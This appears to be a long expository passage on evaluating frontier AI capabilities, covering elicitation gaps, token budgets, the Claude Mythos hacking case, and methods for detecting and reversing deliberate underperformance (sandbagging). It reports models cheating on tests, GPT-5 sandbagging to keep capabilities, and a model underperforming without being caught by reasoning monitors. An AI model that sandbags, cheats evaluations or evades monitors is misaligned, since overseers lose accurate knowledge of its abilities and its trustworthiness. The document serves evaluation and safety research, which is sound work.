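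A model that can do a task may still fail through bad luck, but repeated failures put an upper limit on its likely success rate. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each try, it fails 100 times in a row with probability $(1-p)^{100}$. This probability is 5% when $p$ is about 3%, so after 100 failures a tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3%. After $n$ failures in a row, the limit is roughly $3/n$.

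A success rate below 3% can still matter. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing all 100 tries, but someone who runs it 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. The 3% limit applies only to the prompt, tools and model version tested. Another thousand failed tries with a bad prompt would lower the limit for that prompt, but wouldn't show how often the model would succeed with a better one.

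Scores can also be too high, because a model may cheat or remember a published solution. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5 before its release, an automated review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A success is good evidence of ability only after the tester has ruled out cheating and recall.

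### The elicitation gap

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's test score and the score it could reach with better elicitation. Nobody can try every elicitation method, so the second score is never known for certain. If a retest with better elicitation raises the score by ten points, the gap was at least ten points.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad attempt to compare methods. It expressed each improvement as a *compute-equivalent gain*. If a model trained with compute $C$ reaches a certain score with the method, and a model without the method would need compute $C'$ to reach the same score, the gain is $C'/C$. For example, a model with 6 billion parameters, using a program to pick its best answer, beat a model with 175 billion parameters without the program on school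 mathematics. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26.

| Method | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A few worked examples | More than 26 on one language benchmark | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| More samples | Picking the best of 100 answers | More than 26 in mathematics | 200 times |
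| Tools | Calculator, search engine, calendar and others | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | Unchanged |
| Agent program | Searching through and revising solutions | More than 10 in programming | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning | Carefully cleaned scientific text | More than 67 in mathematics | Unchanged |

Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training, although fine-tuning on the scientific text in the table used about 10%. These numbers are rough because Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's experiments, whose benchmarks may have favoured the new methods. A high gain can also mean that extra training compute hardly improves results on that benchmark.

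The two prompting methods in the table add little to newer models, which usually write out their reasoning anyway. Giving a model more time and more chances to answer has become more important.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured these gains at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens per task than published tests usually allow, and let them submit up to 999 answers. When a model's context filled up, a summary replaced the earlier material so the model could keep working. The table shows average gains in percentage points.

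| Benchmark | Subject | Increase in token budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
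| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap because a model with more tokens can also submit more answers. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

Repeated submissions helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gain rose from 9.3 points to 25.2 when the model was told whether each answer was correct. Exam candidates don't normally get this feedback, but a hacker can see whether an exploit worked.

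McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. Someone who can't check the answers would get less from the model than the main results suggest.

The number of attempts also affects scores in developers' own reports. Some of OpenAI's hacking scores are estimates of pass@12, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, while others are based on a single attempt. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts could therefore score either 72% or 10%.

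Tools are harder to assess from these experiments, because each benchmark either gave every model tools or gave them to none. Taylor and colleagues trained some models to underperform on tests, and fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored full performance. Methods of this kind can bring out more capability than prompts. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, cite an argument that prompts give a lower bound on capability, while changing a model's parameters or internal activity gives a more cautious, upper-bound estimate. The second estimate isn't a strict upper bound, because some other change might bring out more.

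### What a larger budget reveals

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AISI uses an 80% success rate in its tests of hacking skills. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit per task from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the time horizon of the leading models from about 2 hours to 14. The numbers are approximate, partly because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of these tasks and used estimates for the rest.

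AISI found that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, millions on one that would take an hour, and billions on one that would take a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. When the limit was below 30 million tokens, no model completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours.

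The token limit also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A tester who keeps the old limit to make results comparable may underestimate the newest models most.

The token budget needed for further gains grows quickly. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on hacking tasks. If each doubling added 5 points, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would add about 22 points, and gaining another 22 would require a budget of a billion tokens.

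An attacker doesn't need much skill to use a larger budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, and that the person running the model needed no particular technical knowledge to do this.

### What testers do now

AISI now tests leading models at several token budgets and reports how success changes with the budget. It is also trying to define a *minimum informative budget*, beyond which more tokens no longer help a model complete harder tasks. If success is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score underestimates what the model can do.

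Outside testers also need information that only the developer has. For GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. The review of the model's reasoning also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming.

Even when a company gives an outside evaluator access, the public may not be able to check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. But readers have to trust its judgement of the redacted evidence, much of which METR itself thought was open to several interpretations.

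Capabilities also become harder to measure as models improve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly all the tasks in METR's collection, which had too few very long tasks to show where it would start to fail.

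New tasks of that length are expensive to prepare. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

METR published results with longer tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress in the skills needed for AI research and says that these skills are becoming harder to measure. Any time horizon also depends on how METR treats the human times. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that including people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, but their doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

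METR also included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures are harder to interpret than failed exploits, because a tester can't automatically check thousands of attempts for a good one.

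### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and limited access to selected organisations because of the model's hacking skills. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these skills, which they attribute to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

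The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos, the new model produced 181 working exploits. Mythos had also reached the top of most of Anthropic's older tests, so the company had it look for unknown flaws in real software, flaws it could not have remembered from its training text.

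Anthropic essentially asked the model to find a security flaw, and gave it a container with the program and its source code. Anthropic ran this about a thousand times on the OpenBSD operating system, for less than $20,000 in total. The most serious flaw the model found was 27 years old, and the run that found it cost less than $50. If only one of the thousand runs found that flaw, a random sample of 100 runs would have had a 90% chance of missing it.

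The word "explicitly" does not rule out training on closely related tasks. Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that make the model better at fixing flaws also make it better at exploiting them. If training rewarded the model for repairing code, it could also have taught the model how code fails. The case therefore supports a limited form of latent learning, in which a model gains an ability that nobody set out to train and shows it when a user asks. A stricter test would need to compare the model with a naive control, such as a version trained without rewards for programming.

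Mythos was much better at the task than Opus 4.6. This difference isn't itself an elicitation gap, because Anthropic gave both models the same experiment. But Opus 4.6 did succeed twice, and more attempts or better tools might have revealed more ability in the older model than Anthropic saw.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review, supports part of Anthropic's account. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and estimated that Mythos was 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws.

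The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so people may have been searching harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search. A security startup gave this some support by claiming that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, but recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

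Blodgett's late-fed rats suddenly made fewer errors when food gave them a reason to use what they knew. A sudden rise in the number of software flaws that models discover could likewise come from new ability, or from a new reason to use an ability that older models already had. Researchers could tell which by giving older models the same budget to search the same unpatched software.

Test results also depended on the version of the model. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. It never completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. In May, AISI reported that a newer version completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new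 AISI tests*. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic had given this newer version to its partners on April 7. AISI's first results therefore seem to have understated the capabilities of the model those partners already had.

Chance may account for some of the difference. A model that succeeds 15% of the time would fail ten attempts in a row about a fifth of the time. The first Cooling Tower result also revealed little about the model's skill with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck earlier, in the ordinary computer network. Both simulations lacked active defenders and didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't show that it could break into a well-defended company.

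### Safety margins and retests

Davidson and colleagues propose a *safety buffer* because later users may get more out of a model than its testers did. Developers would add safeguards before a model reaches the level of capability they consider dangerous. For example, if a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and past retests have raised scores by up to 17 percentage points, the developer could add safeguards at 33%. A margin based on older models may be too small for newer ones, which gain more from extra tokens.

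Latent learning is a reason to test for skills that a developer didn't mean to train. Blodgett's rats learned about a maze where they had never been fed, and Mythos learned to write exploits without explicit training. But neither result makes it likely that a model has any particular dangerous ability, and developers need measurements on AI models, rather than rat experiments, to decide how large a margin to use.

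How easily someone could bring out a hidden ability also matters. Blodgett's rats needed one meal to show what they had learned, while Haney's rats, which had explored their maze, still needed days of practice. An ability that appears after one demonstration calls for a wider margin than one that takes months of expert work to elicit.

Developers should retest when they change the model or give it new tools. A model with poor recall of security reports may do much better once it can search them. Developers should also retest when token prices fall, which AISI notes can give more people access to an ability that was once too expensive.

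A capability can also stay hidden until a new goal calls for it. Spence and Lippitt's rats had no reason to choose the food side until the experimenters made them hungry. Testing a model only on code repair may reveal little about how well it attacks code. Testers can't anticipate every goal, but they can include the harmful ones they already worry about.

### When suspicion has no limit

One objection to this reasoning is that evaluators could blame any failure on the prompt, the budget or the tools, so no result could count as evidence that a model lacks an ability. Reinforcement theorists had a similar freedom to attribute learning in an empty maze to hidden rewards.

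Too much suspicion can also lead to errors. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, testers tried to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming. In the first phase, they wrongly flagged all three that weren't and missed one of the two that were. Training the models didn't reliably tell them apart either, because it sometimes also raised the scores of those that hadn't been underperforming.

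The objection is right about unlimited suspicion, but a failure can be informative without being conclusive. How informative it is depends on how often the test would catch a model that had the ability:

$$\text{odds after failure} = \text{odds before} \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{ability})$$

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has an ability, and that models without it always fail the test. If nine out of ten models with the ability would pass, a failure lowers that chance to about 2%. If only half would pass, the chance falls to about 11%. If no model could pass, it stays at 20%.

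Testers can estimate how often a test identifies capable models by trying it on models with known abilities, such as the password-protected ones that Hofstätter and colleagues trained. They can also check whether giving a model more tokens still improves its score. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual token budget, so a low score there is unlikely to be due to a lack of tokens. A better prompt or a different way of working could still raise it.

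A claim based on a capability test should also specify the resources the model had. For example, if a specified version of a model fails to write an exploit in all 500 attempts, each with a debugger and 50 million tokens, a tester can conclude that its success rate under those conditions is below about 0.6%. Showing that the model can't write exploits under any conditions is almost impossible. A developer can compare the test conditions with the resources a likely attacker could obtain, and repeat the test when attackers can obtain more.

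## Latent ability and deliberate underperformance

A model that fails all 500 attempts to write an exploit may lack the ability. It may also have the ability but fail because the test doesn't elicit it, or it may fail on purpose.

Blodgett's unfed rats had no reason to take the shortest route, because there was no food at the end of it. They weren't hiding their ability. Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) requires a motive to hide. A model has such a motive if, for example, it has a goal and its prompt says that models with high scores will lose the abilities they need to pursue that goal.

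Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, distinguish two kinds of sandbagging. In the developer-induced kind, people instruct or train a model to underperform, usually to study it, so the motive is theirs rather than the model's. In the model-initiated kind, the underperformance comes from the model's own learned objectives or behaviour. Most research so far concerns developer-induced sandbagging.

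A low score looks the same in either case, and it can also have causes outside the model. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's safeguards intercepted some test prompts before they reached Claude Fable 5. Evaluators who used the model through Anthropic's API then got a refusal, which they could count as a failure even though it gave no evidence about the model's knowledge or goals.

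### Evidence that could separate them

The two explanations predict different results when a tester changes the test or looks beyond the score.

| What the tester does | If the ability is only latent | If the model is withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a penalty for high scores | No change | The score rises |
| Compares the score with guessing | Usually at or above chance | Sometimes far below chance |
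| Compares different tasks | Low where the prompt doesn't call for the ability | Low where a high score has a cost |
| Examines internal activity | No sign of deception | Perhaps a sign of deception |
| Trains on a correct answer | The score may rise quickly | The score usually rises quickly |

*Propensities Please* (2026) includes a test of how models respond to incentives, in which they answer data-analysis questions under two conditions. In one, the user's prompt contains only the question. In the other, it adds that the model has already answered ten questions correctly and that models with more than ten correct answers will have some of their abilities removed. A latent ability should stay equally hidden in both conditions, so a lower score in the second suggests a motive for underperforming. However, the system prompt (the developer's instructions) also tells the model to underperform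 covertly on dangerous-capability tests, so a lower score may reflect obedience to that instruction rather than an attempt to keep its abilities.

Clinicians look for scores below chance when they suspect a patient is faking a memory problem. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who guesses gets about 25 right and would get 10 or fewer only about once in 7,000 tests. Someone who scores that low probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

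Small models told to underperform did not show this pattern. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B mostly chose options by their position in the list. This reveals little about what the model knows, since a confused model might do the same. Larger models can score well below chance. When Niyigaba and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B an incentive and an instruction to answer wrongly, it got 6.5% right on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. A tester still has to check that such a model is choosing wrong options, because a model that gives no valid answers will also score below chance.

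Asking a model about sandbagging is less helpful, because ordinary models sometimes confess to it falsely. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B gave false confessions on three of eleven yes-or-no questions, including one about whether its developers had trained it to imitate a weaker model on tests. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B gave false confessions on six.

Comparing a model's results across tasks can help detect deliberate underperformance, because models find it harder to underperform on some tasks than others. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), some models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to underperform, then produced correct code anyway. A model that programs well but fails simple questions about programming may therefore deserve a closer look. But honest models also have uneven abilities. Taylor and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B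 scored 97% at noughts and crosses against a perfect player, counting draws as successes, and did better than some much larger models.

### Models with a password

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues introduced the idea of sandbagging to the study of AI evaluations. As *Option-Order Randomisation* recounts, they showed that leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general performance. To test ways of recovering hidden abilities, researchers need models that provably have them.

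Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They say a model *exhibits* a capability if it produces good answers across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt that tells the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French dictionary isn't, because it supplies the ability being tested. A capability the model possesses is *hidden* from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works. This definition doesn't depend on motive, so it covers latent abilities as well as withheld ones.

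Greenblatt and colleagues made password-locked models by training them to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In the programming task, for example, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code like a model with 1 billion unless it was given the password. The researchers could check the hidden ability by supplying the password, then test whether other methods could bring it out without one.

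On tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one contains less information. Training on one area of mathematics also recovered hidden performance in others. Training on a weaker model's answers often left much of the ability hidden.

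When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the model with rewards instead of demonstrations, the results depended on how well the locked model performed. Reward training recovered most of the model's programming ability but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

These locks may have been easy to undo because the researchers added them after the model had acquired its abilities. To test this, they trained small networks on a simplified task with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these networks took two to four times as much data, though still a small amount.

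A password-locked model can underperform without a motive, because it has learned to give weak answers unless the prompt contains a certain string. In some ways it resembles Park's image generators, which could draw small blue circles but not in response to an ordinary prompt. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their locked models may fall somewhere between models whose abilities testers have failed to elicit and models that scheme.

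In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues used password-locked models to compare ways of recovering hidden abilities. According to Le and colleagues' summary, prompting and fine-tuning could work, but adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity did not. Only fine-tuning worked for code generation, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it for capability tests.

### Two teams and five models

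These experiments tested whether researchers could recover an ability they knew a model had. Taylor and colleagues tested the harder task of identifying which models were deliberately underperforming. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how any of the five had been trained.

Two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked. Without its password, Cedar underperformed on many tests, while Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. A model counted as a sandbagger if its password raised its score on at least one test by 10 percentage points or more. The other three models did not sandbag. Maple sometimes switched languages and Baobab overused double negatives, so odd behavior alone did not prove that a model was sandbagging. Yew was an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that had no effect.

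The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try prompts and examine their internal activity. It then had another 80 hours when it could also train the models, using up to 16 correct demonstrations per test. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
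| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

Even with training, the team judged only two of the five models correctly. After the first phase, it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It had distrusted Yew partly because it expected an apparently larger model to do better than Llama-3.1-8B. The team also misread the results of prompting, because even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised an honest model's score as much as a sandbagger's.

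A better clue came from a *probe*, a classifier the team trained to distinguish a model's internal activity when it was pretending to be honest from when it was pretending to be dishonest. The probe gave high readings for Cedar on many tests. But it also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust it enough to change its verdict. Later analysis showed that the probes would not have caught Oak.

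Training on one correct demonstration was the best method. It raised Cedar above the level it reached with its password, which convinced the team. The team ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking challenge, but when the researchers did so afterwards, its score rose by 35 points. The password had raised it by only 13, so most of the gain can't have come from undoing the lock. The demonstration also had to come from the same test, since training Oak on other tests left its hacking score almost unchanged.

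### Why honest models set off the alarm

Honest models also improved after one demonstration. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the blue team continued to suspect it. An ordinary Llama-3.1-8B gained 10 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems.

Latent learning predicts false alarms like these. A model gains many abilities in pretraining that a particular test prompt may fail to bring out, and a demonstration can show it which ones to use. Similarly, mice licked at both tones while water was available, but probe trials showed that they already knew which tone meant water. A sudden improvement is evidence that a learner already had an ability, but not that it was deliberately hiding it.

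The cross-task results support this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B also gained 10 points on BIG-Bench Hard after training on a single programming example, which is unlikely to have taught it much about those problems. More likely, the training led the model to answer in a more suitable way, which let it use abilities it already had.

Other gains came from teaching. In noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration, because the opponent always responded in the same way and a model could repeat the winning moves. Latent ability therefore explains only some of the false alarms.

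Detectors based on noise have a similar problem. They make small random changes to a model's parameters. In theory, this raises a sandbagging model's score by disrupting its withholding, and lowers an honest model's score. Taylor and colleagues found that the best score under noise was on average 9.4% above normal on tasks where models were sandbagging, and 3.8% above where they performed well. The difference was too inconsistent to identify a sandbagger reliably.

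Gan and Isola (2026) show in *Neural Thickets* that ordinary models can gain from random changes. They made 5,000 randomly altered copies of a model, kept the 50 that did best on training problems and had them vote on each answer. On MATH-500, this raised the score of a base version of OLMo3 from 31.3% to 59.3%. Voting among answers from the unaltered model reached only 36.2%, so voting alone doesn't explain the gain.

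Gan and Isola argue that OLMo3 was not sandbagging, because its training data and methods are public and include nothing meant to make it underperform. They also found that random changes were more likely to improve the score in larger models, so noise could cause more false alarms as models grow. However, a detector that tries only a few random changes would see smaller gains than a search through 5,000, and Gan and Isola attribute some of their gains to better formatting.

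If sandbagging is rare, even a test with a modest rate of false alarms can flag mostly honest models. Suppose that 10 models in 1,000 are sandbagging, and that one demonstration raises the scores of all 10, and of one honest model in five, by at least 10 points. A test that flags every such gain will flag the 10 sandbaggers and 198 honest models, so fewer than 5% of the flagged models will be sandbagging.

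Naive controls would show how much an honest model normally gains from training. A tester could also compare scores before and after training, with and without a penalty for scoring high. Suppose a model scores 50% without the penalty and 30% with it, then scores 60% in both conditions after one demonstration. The 10-point gain without the penalty could come from latent ability or from teaching. The gain with the penalty is 20 points larger, which suggests that the penalty had been lowering the score. This comparison would not detect a motive to underperform that applied equally in both conditions.

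Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train away possible sandbagging even if they can't detect it. This approach makes sense for estimating dangerous capabilities, since an ability can do harm whether or not the model was hiding it. The approach is less helpful for deciding whether to trust a model with other work, because a model that deliberately fails tests may deceive people elsewhere.

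### Recovering abilities through internal activity

Two papers from 2026 report bringing out withheld abilities by changing a model's internal activity. If withholding leaves a distinctive pattern in that activity, researchers might be able to distinguish withheld ability from latent ability without relying on how quickly a score rises.

Le and colleagues studied eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. At a given layer, a model's activity is a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers calculated the average difference between this activity when the model answered honestly and when it withheld answers. This gives a direction, $v$, scaled to length 1. They then changed the activity as follows:

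$$h \mapsto h - (h^\top v)\,v + t^* v$$

The quantity $h^\top v$ measures how far the activity lies along that direction. The formula replaces this amount with $t^*$, the average value from honest answers, and adds no information about the question.

Applying this change at five layers recovered 94% to 101% of the difference between the models' withheld and honest scores, about as much as fine-tuning did. Noise recovered at most 3% of it. Two to five pairs of honest and withheld answers were enough to find the direction.

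In one model, the average value along the direction was −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. As the researchers raised the value, performance stayed low until around 30, about 60% of the way from locked to unlocked, then rose sharply. Setting the value to zero therefore recovered only about a third of the ability on average. Le and colleagues think this explains why earlier attempts to steer locked models failed.

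The direction carried over well between subjects. A direction found with school science questions also recovered withheld answers about hazardous biology. Used as a detector, it separated honest from withheld answers almost perfectly on the new subject. The direction seems to represent whether the model is withholding an answer, rather than the subject of the question.

A direction found in a model told to underperform recovered almost none of the withheld performance in a model trained to underperform. Used as a detector from one kind to the other, it scored 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Models trained through reward to underperform had a third direction, though the same method worked once the researchers had found it. A detector that works on one kind of deliberate underperformance may therefore miss another.

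Niyigaba and colleagues looked instead at *attention heads*, the parts of a network that pass information between tokens. They gave four models the same 400 questions with honest and sandbagging prompts, and treated two heads as connected if their activity varied together. Under sandbagging, heads had fewer connections within their own groups in all four models and with all four ways of grouping the heads. Rewording the honest prompt produced smaller changes, so the effect doesn't come from wording alone. But the sandbagging prompt also included an instruction to give wrong answers, so the change may reflect that task rather than concealment in general.

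The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections. This recovered more of the withheld performance than switching off random heads, and reduced honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. Training small adjustments to those heads on correct demonstrations worked even better. It raised Llama-3.3-70B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 16.5% to 76.8%. A common form of fine-tuning reached 74.5%, but its results varied much more between runs.

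The two papers report different results for fine-tuning. It recovered 90% or more of the withheld performance in Le's models. In Niyigaba's experiments, full fine-tuning raised two password-locked Mistral models to only 28% and 18% accuracy, while the adjusted heads brought both above 50%. Because the experiments used different models and training data, they don't show which method is better in general, but the speed of recovery does depend on the training method as well as the reason for the low score.

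Both papers compare sandbagging models with honest ones that already show the ability. A better test of whether these internal signals indicate a motive would include an honest model whose ability is latent. If such a model produced the same signals, they would be useful for finding hidden abilities but not for identifying deception.

### Underperformance without instructions

The main limitation of these studies is that researchers built most of the test models to underperform. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that chooses to sandbag may be easier to catch, because it may need to reason about that choice in text that testers can read. Its hidden abilities may also be harder to elicit than those of a password-locked model. Le and colleagues say nobody has tested whether their method works on naturally occurring sandbagging.

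The closest evidence to unprompted sandbagging comes from tests that give a model a goal and a reason to score low, without telling it to do so. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, from Apollo Research, reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities it could use to pursue a long-term goal. Goals in the system prompt strongly affected how deceptively it behaved. By contrast, METR had judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging in METR's pre-release tests. Both findings can be right, because a model may sandbag when a test supplies a goal and a threat but not in ordinary capability tests.

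According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests without being detected by systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI says this finding rests largely on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, so it shows an ability rather than an inclination. In OpenAI's broader tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions.

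Good behaviour in such tests is also hard to interpret. The news site Transformer reports that Astra mentioned being tested much more often than its predecessor did, and that Apollo Research thought this made its tests less valuable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that not observing failures doesn't prove the model is reliable in other settings.

In a convincing unprompted case, a model would score lower when it worked out for itself that a high score has consequences, without having been given a goal or told to underperform. Researchers would also have to show that it had the ability all along. They could do this with Cedar and Oak by supplying a password, but an unprompted case would have no password. If they used training to recover the ability, they would have to rule out that the training had taught it.
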